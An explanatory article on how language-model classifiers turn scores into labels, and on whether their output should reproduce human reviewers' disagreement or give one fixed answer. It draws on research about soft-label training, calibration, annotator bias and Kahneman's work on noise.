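# Human-like uncertainty or deterministic answers in language-model classifiers

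## What a language-model classifier outputs, and what "uncertain" and "deterministic" mean

A language-model classifier is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, used to assign cases to one of a fixed set of categories. A case may be a social-media post that might break a rule, a patient whose urgency a hospital has to rate, or a claim to be checked against a document. Skilled people often disagree about such cases, and a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Anyone who builds a classifier therefore has to decide what it should do when a case has no agreed answer.

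Suppose a platform asks 100 trained reviewers whether a post breaks its rule against harassment, and 60 say yes and 40 say no. The post's label distribution is the share of people who choose each category, here 60/40. Researchers call this kind of disagreement among qualified people human label variation.

### From scores to a label

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds between 50,000 and 150,000 tokens according to Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, a paper on reading uncertainty from these scores. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Your Uncertainty*, a guide for social scientists who use language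 models, give the version that includes a temperature:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If only two answers matter, "Yes, it breaks the rule" and "No", the probabilities depend only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0.405 (the natural logarithm of 1.5) gives odds of 1.5 to 1 at T = 1, which is 60% Yes and 40% No. Suppose this happens to match the reviewers' split.

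Dividing the scores by T raises the odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5, a 60/40 split, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, becomes 1.5 squared, or 2.25 to 1, which is about 69/31.

| Temperature | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The formula has no value at exactly T = 0, and in practice a setting of zero means "take the most probable token".

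Nothing so far is random. Chen and colleagues distinguish the network, which produces the probabilities, from the decoding strategy, which picks a token from them. One strategy, sampling, draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. At T = 1 it prints Yes on 60% of runs, and two runs on the same post agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The other strategy picks the most probable token. It prints Yes every time, as it would for a post at 99/1, so a reader can't tell from the output whether the case was close.

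Chen and colleagues note that always choosing the most likely token makes prose repetitive and monotonous, so developers of chat systems have a reason to sample instead. That reason matters little when the output is a one-word label, and Zhang and colleagues hold that classification calls for minimal variation in the output, while creative work calls for some.

In a real system, a label's probability may be split across several tokens. If "Yes" gets 0.40, "yes" gets 0.14, "No" gets 0.36 and other tokens share the last 0.10, the two labels have totals of 0.54 and 0.36. Rescaling these to sum to one gives 60/40 again. Chen and colleagues describe this kind of grouping, but for their own experiments they preferred a prompt that restricts the model to a small set of permitted answers.

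### Three ways to obtain a probability

The most direct method is to read the internal scores, which takes a single run and does not depend on which token the system happens to draw. To test whether the scores help predict real outcomes, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, classify 100,000 news items as good or bad for a company's share price, and compared its answers with the share's movement that day. They ranked the answers by how far the model's probability was from 50% (10 points for the harassment post). The model was right about 64.7% of the time in the top fifth and about 51% in the bottom fifth, which is barely better than chance. They used only the ranking because earlier studies had found that models' probabilities are often too extreme. Calibration is a separate question, which is whether outcomes given a 60% probability happen 60% of the time.

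A second method is to run the classifier many times and count the answers. It needs no access to the scores, so it works with any model. Zhang and colleagues give 5 to 20 runs as the usual number, which is a small sample. The standard error of a share p counted over n independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that answers Yes 60% of the time, ten runs give a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 15 percentage points. Only about a quarter of ten-run batches contain exactly six Yes answers, and in about one batch in six, No is the majority answer. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes 96 runs. Rare answers are even harder to measure, since a label with a 2% chance will be absent from about four in five batches of ten runs.

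The count also depends on the temperature, so a published frequency means little unless the temperature is reported with it. At T = 0.5 the frequency converges on 69% as the number of runs grows, and at T = 0 it is ten out of ten. Chen and colleagues object to repeated sampling partly because it mixes the model's own uncertainty with randomness from the decoding strategy.

The third way to get a probability is to ask the model to write one along with the label. This stated probability is easy to obtain, but it is more generated text and depends on the text before it. Chen and colleagues showed this by repeatedly running the same news items with a prompt that asked for (A) positive or (B) negative, followed by a confidence between 0 and 1. For the same item, the stated confidence was on average 0.0337 higher when the model's sampled answer was A than when it was B. The difference is small,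 but the news item had not changed, so the stated confidence depended partly on which letter was sampled. Stated confidence and internal scores ranked the predictions in roughly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.74). However, selecting trades by internal scores improved the performance of the paper's test portfolio, while selecting them by stated confidence did not.

### Why reasoning models usually leave only two of them

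A reasoning model is a language model whose developers have trained it to write out intermediate steps before it answers. For such a model the internal score on the final label no longer measures what a user wants to know. Write r for one possible chain of reasoning. The probability of a Yes is then a sum over all of them:

p(Yes | post) = Σ_r p(r | post) × p(Yes | post, r)

The score on the last token gives only the label's probability given the one chain of reasoning that the model wrote. Suppose that 60% of chains conclude that the post targets a named person, 40% conclude that it is rough humour, and the label is close to certain after either conclusion. Every run would then show a score near 100%, even though the runs split 60/40 between the two conclusions. The number of possible chains grows exponentially with length, so nobody can add them all up. The practical substitute is to run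 the model repeatedly and count how often it gives each label.

Providers have also restricted access to token probabilities and temperature settings. Zhang and colleagues observed in 2025 that many leading reasoning models had stopped exposing token probabilities. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and token-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning, and two of the models it covers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, cannot run without reasoning. Reasoning is also always on in Claude Fable 5.1, and a request to disable it returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, ignores any temperature a user sends, according to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which resells access to models.

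However, OpenAI still lets developers turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and its instruction to remove the token probabilities applies only while reasoning is on. People who run an open model on their own machines can also read every score it computes, though they can't compute the sum over chains either. With the strongest commercial models, a user who wants a probability has to run the model repeatedly and count the answers, without being able to choose the temperature, or ask the model for a number.

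### Three kinds of human uncertainty

"Uncertain" is as ambiguous for people as it is for models. Each reviewer cast one vote, so the 60/40 split measures how much the reviewers disagreed, not how sure any of them was. All 100 might be certain of their answer, with 60 voting one way and 40 the other. In a different group, every reviewer might put the chance of a violation at 60% and vote for the likelier answer, which would make the tally 100 to 0 even though all of them were unsure. Measuring individual confidence requires a separate question, because it can't be worked out from the votes.

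The same reviewer may also call the post a violation on Monday morning and let it pass on Friday afternoon. A single round of votes cannot show how much of the 60/40 split comes from such changes. If no reviewer ever changes their answer, a second round reproduces every vote. If each reviewer in effect tosses a 60/40 coin, the second round is again close to 60/40, but only about 52 of the 100 are likely to repeat their own answer. The platform has to show the same people the same post twice to tell these cases apart.

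Running a model repeatedly on the same input and counting its answers resembles asking one reviewer the same question repeatedly. A model's stated probability resembles a reviewer's answer when asked how sure she is. Neither is the same as polling 100 different people, so anyone who calls a model's uncertainty "human-like" needs to specify which human quantity it should match.

Machine-learning papers more often divide uncertainty by its source. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with perfect knowledge. The reviewers might disagree because the screenshot cuts off the rest of the conversation, which more context would resolve, or because the word "harassment" is vague, which more context would not resolve. Zhang and colleagues do not try to separate the two kinds when they measure a model, because they hold that users always observe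 a mixture of both.

### Three kinds of determinism

Engineers call a system deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. For a classifier, that definition doesn't specify what counts as the same input or the same output.

In the strictest sense, a deterministic model returns identical text, character for character, whenever it is given the same input. In a looser sense, it only has to return the same label, which is what repeat stability measures. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero, and counted the questions on which all ten runs agreed. On a task about humorous edits to film and band titles, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions, but the same text for none of them. On college mathematics, the text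 again never matched, and the answer stayed the same for only half of the questions. Setting the temperature to zero evidently did not guarantee even the same label on these commercial and hosted services, for technical reasons related to how providers run the models.

This count is strict, because a single differing run in ten marks a question as unstable. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found much less variation in models that process data. The text differed in about 1% to 7% of cases, while the answers were equivalent more than 99% of the time. A second language model judged equivalence, so the 99% figure depends on that model's criteria. In both studies, the text varied more than the answers did. For a classifier, the label matters more than the words around it, provided that the software that extracts the label can handle the variation.

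A model's average score can stay steady even when many of its labels change between runs. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same general-knowledge questions ten times and called an answer stable if at least nine of the ten runs agreed. At temperature 1, Llama-3-8B-instruct, a small model, scored almost the same in every round (61.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points), but its answers were stable on only half of the questions. Answers that changed from wrong to right offset those that changed from right to wrong. A platform that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice if users got different rulings on the same post.

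A stable answer can also be wrong. In the same study, the larger Llama-3.3-70B at temperature 0.3 gave stable answers to 98% of the questions, and its answers to 18% of all the questions were stable but wrong. These models are old and the exact rates will not carry over to current ones, but repeating a question still cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time.

The third kind of determinism is giving the same label when the wording of the input changes but its meaning doesn't. A user may post the same insult with two words swapped, or a developer may change "Does this post break the rule?" to "Is this post a violation?" Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which small changes to a prompt, such as listing the options in another order, led to opposite results. A classifier can lack this kind of determinism even if it always gives the same answer to identical input. For example,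 it might return Yes every time in a thousand runs with one phrasing and No every time with another.

### What to report and what to decide

A classifier's output can therefore be both uncertain and deterministic. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the network computes the probabilities for a fixed prompt without any randomness, leaving hardware effects aside. A classifier built on those probabilities can report "60%" for the harassment post on every run. If a classifier instead samples a label and prints only that, its answer varies from run to run, even though each answer looks definite.

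The platform still has to decide whether to remove the post or leave it up, and the classifier's report of 60% doesn't settle that. With the same report, the platform could use a cut-off at 50% or 90%, refer the post to a human moderator, or decide by lottery.

There are four competing views on how to answer these questions. The first is that a classifier should reproduce human disagreement, so its output for this post should show the reviewers' 60/40 split. The second is that it should give one fixed answer, so that this post and any other with the same meaning always get the same label. The third is that the classifier should report a probability, and a decision rule set in advance should turn it into an action. This rule is usually a threshold that reflects how bad each of the two possible errors would be. The fourth is that some decisions should be made by lottery, with odds the platform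 has chosen deliberately, when the case is close and a fixed rule would make the same people lose every time.

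## The case for reproducing human disagreement

People who want a classifier to reproduce human disagreement argue that reviewers often split because more than one answer is reasonable. On this view, a classifier that puts 99% on "Yes" for a post that split reviewers 60/40 misrepresents it. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gave this kind of disagreement its name.

Machine-learning projects usually ask several people to label each example, keep the majority answer as the "gold label" and discard the rest. Plank accepts this for questions such as whether a picture contains a bird, but argues that for a question like "Is this comment toxic?" it assumes a single truth that may not exist. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the two sides can't both be right. Labels can vary because a text is ambiguous, a labeller is unsure, people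 hold different views, or several options are correct. She counts slips of attention as errors, not variation. A project that keeps one label per example trains and scores its model against that label, so its developers never find out how the model handles examples that people label differently.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, had already tested whether such splits are real or just noise. They used natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each of 500 sentence pairs from five existing datasets, 50 people moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". Removing unreliable raters and unusable answers left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

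If disagreement is only noise around one true answer, the ratings for a sentence pair should form a single bell curve, perhaps a wide one for a hard pair. If people read the sentences in two different ways, the ratings should form two humps. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set ten ratings aside, fitted both kinds of curve to the rest, and checked which predicted the ten better. In 20% of the pairs, they found a second group of ratings with more than a fifth of the weight. In one such pair, the answer depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Where the two kinds of curve differed, the one with several humps nearly always predicted the unseen ratings better. Most pairs had one consensus answer, so the result supports keeping the full distribution for a sizeable minority of cases.

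The two researchers tested whether raters disagreed only because they lacked context and each filled the gaps differently. They collected ratings on new material with three amounts of context, and the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. They called this result exploratory, since longer texts are also more tiring to judge. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that showing reviewers the rest of a conversation would always settle a disputed post.

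In *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (November 2025, revised July 2026), Singh, Tiwari and colleagues make the stronger claim that where annotators legitimately disagree, the label distribution is itself the correct thing to train on, not a noisy estimate of some hidden right answer. For example, they consider a model that reports 60% on a 60/40 split more valuable than one that reports 100%.

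### How soft-label training works

A soft label is a training target that keeps the whole label distribution. For the harassment post, a developer who uses majority labels records "Yes: 1, No: 0". One who uses soft labels records "Yes: 0.6, No: 0.4". The rest of the procedure can stay the same. The model reads the post and gives "Yes" some probability q. A formula called cross-entropy compares q with the target and produces a number, the loss, which is lower for better predictions. The training software then changes the model's internal weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over many cases. With two categories and a target share p for "Yes", the formula is:

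loss = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

For the soft label, p is 0.6. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, at 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6. For the majority label, p is 1 and the second term disappears. The remaining loss, −ln q, falls until q reaches 1.

| Model's probability of Yes | Loss with soft label | Loss with majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.511 |
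| 80% | 0.778 | 0.223 |
| 90% | 0.984 | 0.105 |
| 99% | 1.848 | 0.010 |

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the "Yes" and "No" scores is q − p, where q is the model's probability of "Yes" and p is the label's. If the model currently gives "Yes" 90%, the slope is 0.3 with the soft label of 60%, so training narrows the gap until it settles at 0.405, the value that gives 60% at a temperature of 1. With the majority label, the slope is −0.1, so training widens the gap, and it can keep growing without limit.

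The minimum soft-label loss for this post is 0.673, the entropy of the 60/40 split. Entropy measures how spread out the votes are and is zero when they are unanimous. Any loss above this minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the prediction is from the votes. At q = 0.9, it is 0.984 − 0.673 = 0.311.

The 100% optimum assumes that the model can tell this post apart from others. On new posts, a model trained on majority labels may well output 60%, but that means about 60% of similar posts had a "Yes" majority. Posts with 95-to-5 and 55-to-45 votes for "Yes" have the same label in the training data.

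### What changes when models train on votes

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) reported the first large experiment of this kind in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They collected 511,400 human judgments, about 51 per picture, on 10,000 low-resolution photographs from CIFAR10, a standard image collection with ten categories. They then trained eight types of image-recognition network either on these judgments or on the collection's original single labels. Training on the judgments raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR10 pictures, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a harder set with less typical pictures, such as zebras under "horse". Cross-entropy against the correct labels improved more, falling from 0.7 to 0.5 on the CIFAR10 pictures and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the harder set. The networks trained on judgments were also much less confident when they were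 wrong.

Singh and colleagues extended the comparison to text. They left large pretrained networks unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top, ten times for each type of label. They used three datasets. ChaosNLI has 3,113 sentence pairs for the inference task, each with 100 votes. POPQUORN has 3,700 texts that people rated for politeness on five levels. The third dataset has 1,103 pictures from the collection by Peterson and colleagues, sampled to range from near-consensus to strong disagreement.

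| Dataset | Votes per case | Accuracy (majority → soft) | KL divergence from votes (majority → soft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.367 → 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.430 → 0.361 |
| Pictures | 50 | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.596 → 0.406 |

Soft-label training cut KL divergence by 32% on the pictures and by 13% and 16% on the two text datasets, a mean of about 20%. The abstract wrongly gives 32% as the average. Some improvement was expected because soft-label training minimises KL divergence, so the accuracy figures are more informative. Accuracy rose significantly on ChaosNLI, and the small differences on the other two datasets could be due to chance, so matching the votes did not make the models worse at finding the majority answer.

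Singh and colleagues also measured whether the models were more uncertain on the cases that divided people more. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the entropy of the predictions and the entropy of the votes more than doubled, from 0.130 to 0.284, but the higher correlation still accounts for only about 8% of the variation in how much people disagreed. They tested small classifiers and left generative language models to later work.

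Corrected labels may also explain the accuracy gains in the 2019 image study. Collecting 50 new votes on a picture can correct a wrong original label, which would help a network even without soft labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects. They had 480 people label images of digits, with about six people per image. For each image, participants answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. Some images were handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and others were computer-made blends of two digits. The new majority differed from the original label on about 3% of the handwritten digits and about 33% of the blends.

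The researchers then trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels, and scored them all against the new majority. On the blends that had divided people, correcting the labels added 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the network, and switching from majority to soft labels added another 4.4 to 6.3. On the disputed handwritten digits, correction changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.7 points, and soft labels added 0.9 to 4.9. Soft labels therefore improved accuracy beyond the effect of correction, although some of the gains on handwriting were small compared with the variation between training runs.

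The blends originally came with label distributions generated by a neural network, so human and model uncertainty could be compared as training targets. The gap was largest for LeNet, one of the three networks trained, on the disputed blends. Its KL divergence from the human votes was 1.612 after training on the model-generated distributions, 0.905 after training on human majority labels, and 0.479 after training on human soft labels. Even training on a single majority answer from people thus brought LeNet closer to human uncertainty than training on full distributions from a model. A developer who saves money by having another model produce soft labels can't assume that they will resemble human votes. Pavlovic and colleagues warn that their result covers only one method of generating labels, and that results on digits are weak evidence about text or medical images.

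### Why calibration against the majority misleads

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that a model that matched the votes perfectly would do badly on expected calibration error, the most common test of calibration. The test groups predictions by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of predictions that were correct. The model would do badly because, on disputed cases, "correct" usually means "the same as the majority label".

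Suppose annotators vote 60/40 for "Yes" on each of 100 posts, and a classifier reports 60% for each. Because "Yes" is always the majority label, the classifier is right on 100% of the posts with 60% confidence, a calibration error of 40 points. It could eliminate this error only by reporting 100%, which would misstate the votes.

To show the effect on real data, Baan and colleagues built an "oracle" that repeats the human vote shares for each sentence pair in part of ChaosNLI. Its calibration error was 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language classifier, matched the majority on only 74% of the pairs but had a lower error of 0.14. ChaosNLI exaggerates the problem because its creators selected pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed. On a dataset where nearly everyone agrees, the two ways of measuring would give almost the same result.

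They propose comparing the two distributions case by case instead. One of their measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. For the harassment post, a prediction of 100/0 is 0.4 away from the votes, and 60/40 is at distance zero. They used this measure to examine a popular remedy for overconfidence, which divides all of a model's scores by a constant, as a temperature setting does. With a constant of 2, RoBERTa's calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. A model can therefore have a very low calibration error and still be far from the votes on individual cases.

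The argument for matching human votes depends on what the classifier's probability is supposed to predict. If 60% of reviewers would say "Yes" to a post, then 60% is the right probability that a randomly chosen reviewer would say "Yes", but it is too low as the probability that the majority would. Some cases also have an outcome that doesn't depend on votes. A hospital can later learn whether a patient was seriously ill, and it would rather have a probability that predicts the illness than one that predicts how nurses vote. The argument for matching votes is strongest when there is no such outcome, as when reviewers judge whether a post breaks a rule against harassment.

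### Careless, prejudiced and unrepresentative reviewers

Votes also contain mistakes, and a soft label includes them. Suppose one reviewer in ten clicks at random. A post that every careful reviewer would call a violation then gets about 95% of the votes, and a real 60/40 split becomes 59/41. Random clicking therefore mainly harms the labels on clear cases, where it creates doubt that a majority vote would have removed.

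Researchers can reduce this damage by screening out careless annotators. Peterson and colleagues inserted an obvious picture after every 20 pictures and dropped 14 of their 2,571 participants for doing badly on them. Pavlovic and colleagues excluded anyone who failed one of three such checks. Random carelessness is also a poor explanation for the second peaks that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found in ratings, since it would scatter the ratings instead of gathering them around a second answer. But screening annotators does not catch a careless vote from a normally careful person, and Plank lists separating errors from real variation among the field's open problems.

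Prejudice is harder to deal with because it is consistent. If 40 of 100 reviewers let the post pass because they dislike the group it attacks, a new panel with the same attitudes will produce the same 40%. Repeated polling can't show whether the votes reflect prejudice or an honest difference in interpretation, and a model trained on them will learn the prejudice. Plank acknowledges that annotators' backgrounds influence their labels and that amplifying some voices might harm others. She replies that majority labels leave out underrepresented groups altogether.

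That is a good argument against majority voting. If 60 of the 100 reviewers shared the prejudice, the majority label would be "No", and the training data would not show that the other 40 saw harassment. The argument is weaker against a platform that writes a precise rule and trains its reviewers to apply it, because that platform has grounds for calling some of the votes wrong.

The split also depends on who is on the panel. If 90% of one community and 30% of another would call the post a violation, a panel with 50 people from each splits 60/40, which describes neither community. A panel with 80 from the first and 20 from the second splits 78/22. Baan and colleagues concede that one population's votes are not universally correct, and that an average over subgroups may not represent any of them. The raters in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's study, for example, were all workers on one online platform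 who lived in five English-speaking countries.

Plank urges researchers to publish each annotator's individual labels and, where they can do so responsibly, information about the annotators' backgrounds. A platform with these records could reweight the votes to match its users, or report the two communities separately. The soft label alone doesn't allow this, because it records each answer's share of the votes but not who cast them. A platform that adopts this view therefore still has to choose a panel of annotators and justify its choice.

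### Reporting the split and drawing a verdict from it

A classifier can reproduce the reviewers' split by reporting "60% Yes" on every run, or by sampling its verdict so that it answers Yes in about 60% of runs. The papers that make the case for human label variation defend only the first method. Plank wants researchers to train and evaluate models on the reviewers' votes. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recommend passing the uncertainty on, so that whoever builds the final application can decide how to handle disputed cases. Baan and colleagues treat choosing a single answer as a separate step after the model produces its probabilities, and note that this step usually picks the most probable category.

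Peterson and colleagues also trained networks on single labels drawn at random from the votes. If the training software picks "Yes" as the target 60% of the time and "No" otherwise, the average loss is 0.6 × (−ln q) + 0.4 × (−ln(1 − q)), where q is the network's probability for "Yes". This is the same as the soft-label loss. The random draws happen only during training, so the finished network can still output a steady 60%.

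In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) come closest to wanting random output. They trained language models to vary their sampled words as much as people vary their choices. They used text passages for which about 40 people had each guessed the next word, and trained Mistral-7B-IT, an instruction-following model, on one copy of each passage for every human guess. The equivalent for the harassment post would be 100 copies, 60 with the answer "Yes" and 40 with "No". The average total variation distance between the model's sampled words and the human guesses fell from 0.812 to 0.499. The distance between two halves of the human group was 0.443, so the model came fairly close to the best result anyone could expect.

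They wanted variety in open-ended text, where several next words may all be good, and they do not propose random verdicts. In their test on a small set of factual questions with one right answer, Mistral-7B-IT answered correctly less often after the training than before, although GPT-2, a smaller and older model, improved somewhat from a low starting point. A moderation system has to handle clear violations as well as cases on which people disagree, so a developer who trains it to vary its answers would need to check that it still answers the clear ones consistently.

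## The case for giving the same answer every time

People who want a classifier to give one fixed answer appeal to fairness and accuracy. If two users post the same insult and the platform removes only one post, it has treated the users unequally. If the rule has one correct reading, the platform has also made at least one mistake.

Both arguments are best known from *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They call unwanted variation in judgments of the same problem "noise" and count it as a form of error, separate from bias. An earlier magazine article, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues' *Noise* (2016), explains the difference with a bathroom scale. A scale that always reads four pounds too low is biased but not noisy, while one that gives different readings when the same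 person steps on it twice is noisy.

Criminal sentencing shows most clearly why inconsistent answers are unfair. In one study, summarised in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the average sentence was seven years, and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Kahneman made the same argument about business when he told UBS, the Swiss bank, that it is unfair for a customer's premium to depend on which underwriter handles the file.

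The argument applies only to "unwanted" variation. According to The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, Kahneman agreed that diversity of opinion is often desirable, but considered variation unwanted in systems that are meant to speak with "one voice", such as courts and insurers. A platform that enforces a single rule is arguably such a system. It could still poll 100 reviewers about a post and keep the 60/40 split on file, as Plank recommends, as long as it gives the same ruling to everyone who posts the same text. Plank treats the 40 dissenting votes as information about the post, while a noise auditor treats them as a sign that the outcome depends on who happened to review it.

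### What a noise audit measures

In a noise audit, several professionals judge the same cases independently, and the auditor measures how much their answers differ. Kahneman and his co-authors helped two financial companies run one. Managers wrote realistic case files. About 70 employees in the first company and 50 in the second spent half a day assigning dollar amounts to two to four cases each, as they would in their normal work. Each company completed the exercise in one day so that nobody could leak the cases, and the employees did not know the study was about reliability.

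For each case, the researchers took every pair of employees and divided the difference between their two amounts by the average of the two. If one employee says $600 and another says $1,000, the difference is $400 and the average is $800, so the noise index for that pair is 50%. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 6 | 4 |
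| Lowest and highest noise index | 34% and 62% | 46% and 70% |
| Average noise index | 48% | 60% |
| Average among staff with five or more years' experience | 46% | 62% |

The 2021 book gives similar figures for an insurance company. Strategy+business's *How noisy is your company* reports a median difference of 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43% between adjusters valuing identical claims. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise* gives the example of one underwriter setting a premium of $9,500 and another setting $16,700, a difference of 55%. These percentages come from few companies and few cases, so they are a weak guide to other professions, but they are several times what the executives expected.

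These audits compared different people, but running a classifier twice is more like asking one person twice. Kahneman and his co-authors also cite studies of this. When software developers estimated the time for the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71% on average. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their two sets of ratings was only 0.61.

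A developer can measure a classifier's noise without knowing the correct labels, by running each post through it twice and counting how many labels change. Each change reveals an error, because two different labels for the same post can't both be right.

### Why removing noise reduces error

Suppose an insurer's staff estimate the value of a claim, and an expert later establishes the true value. Half the staff are $30,000 too high and half are $10,000 too low. In thousands of dollars, the errors are +30 and −10. Their average, the bias, is 10. Each error is 20 from that average, and this spread (the standard deviation) is the noise. The squared errors are 900 and 100, so the mean squared error is 500, which equals the bias squared plus the noise squared (10² + 20²).

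The same sum works for any set of errors. Write each error as b + d, where b is the bias and d is that error's deviation from it:

mean of (b + d)² = b² + 2b × (mean of d) + (mean of d²)

The deviations average zero by definition, so the middle term disappears and leaves:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

If all the staff gave the group's average estimate, the noise would be zero and the mean squared error would fall from 500 to 100. However, a noiseless system with a bias of 25 would have a mean squared error of 625, which is worse than the noisy staff's 500. A noiseless system improves on the staff only if its bias is below √500, or about 22.4.

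Squaring the errors also keeps high estimates from canceling out low ones. This suits insurance, because an insurer loses money on a policy if the premium is too low and may lose the customer if it is too high.

Consistency alone doesn't bring the error down to 100. If the insurer picks one employee at random to value every such claim, its estimates will never conflict, but the squared error will be either 900 or 100 depending on whom it picked, and 500 on average. Moving everyone to the average estimate does bring it down to 100. Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) quotes an interview in which Kahneman said that combining the judgments of 12 underwriters would eliminate the noise and leave the bias. If their errors are independent, the noise in this example would not disappear but shrink from 20 to 20/√12, or 5.8, and the mean squared error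 would fall to about 133.

A language model that replaces 50 reviewers resembles the single employee more than the average of 12. One reviewer's odd reactions are noise when other reviewers handle most of the cases, but a single model's odd reactions become bias because it decides every case. Econlib quotes the book's claim that most noise comes from how particular judges react to particular defendants, rather than from some judges being stricter overall. A developer who checks only that a model removes about as many posts as the human team did could therefore miss most of the ways it differs from them.

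### Simple formulas and the judges they imitate

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) that a consistent copy of a judge can be more accurate than the judge. In his data, 29 clinical psychologists had used personality-test scores to decide whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was neurotic or psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that added up the test scores with the weights that best predicted that psychologist's judgments. He did not use the patients' true diagnoses to fit the formulas, so the only thing a formula could add was applying the same weights to every patient. The psychologists' judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the true diagnoses, and the formulas did slightly better, at 0.31.

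Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, collected several such comparisons in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In one, judges predicted the grades of graduate students. Their predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.33 on average, compared with 0.50 for formulas modelled on the judges. Dawes also replaced the judges' weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each, so that a higher test score still counted in a student's favour. The random formulas averaged 0.51, and a formula with equal weights reached 0.60. The judges evidently knew which facts mattered, but their way of weighing them added little.

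Kahneman and his co-authors based their practical advice on this research. To predict loan defaults, for example, they would pick six to eight facts that clearly matter, such as assets and liabilities, and weight them equally. They report that in several hundred contests over 60 years, algorithms were more accurate than professionals in about half and roughly tied in the rest. They attribute the algorithms' performance mainly to consistency, since a formula always returns the same output for the same input.

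This evidence supports fixed rules better than it supports language models. A formula that adds up test scores isn't affected by the order of the words in an application letter, but a small change in wording can reverse a language model's answer. Kahneman and his colleagues count the influence of irrelevant factors, such as the weather or a judge's mood, as noise. By that standard, a model that always gives the same answer to the same input is still noisy if swapping two words in a post changes the ruling. They also concede that formulas may be impractical when the inputs are idiosyncratic or hard to code, which is when people turn to language models.

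### What sampling costs on a close case

A label is either right or wrong, so the harassment post needs a different calculation from the insurance claim. Suppose the classifier gives the post a 60% chance of breaking the rule, and 60 out of 100 posts with this score do break it. A classifier that always picks the more likely label labels them all Yes and is right 60% of the time.

If 60% of posts break the rule, a classifier that samples its answers says Yes 60% of the time, regardless of which posts those are. Its answer and the truth are both Yes 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both No 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so it is right 52% of the time. Two sampled runs on the same post also agree 52% of the time and contradict each other the other 48%.

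| Probability of the likelier label | Right if it always picks that label | Right if it samples | Two sampled runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 18% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Across 10,000 posts at 60%, sampling produces about 800 extra wrong decisions. The difference is larger if the correct label is defined as the one most reviewers chose, because always answering Yes is then right every time on posts like this one, while sampling is right 60% of the time. If the post has no correct label, neither method is more accurate, but sampling still produces contradictions.

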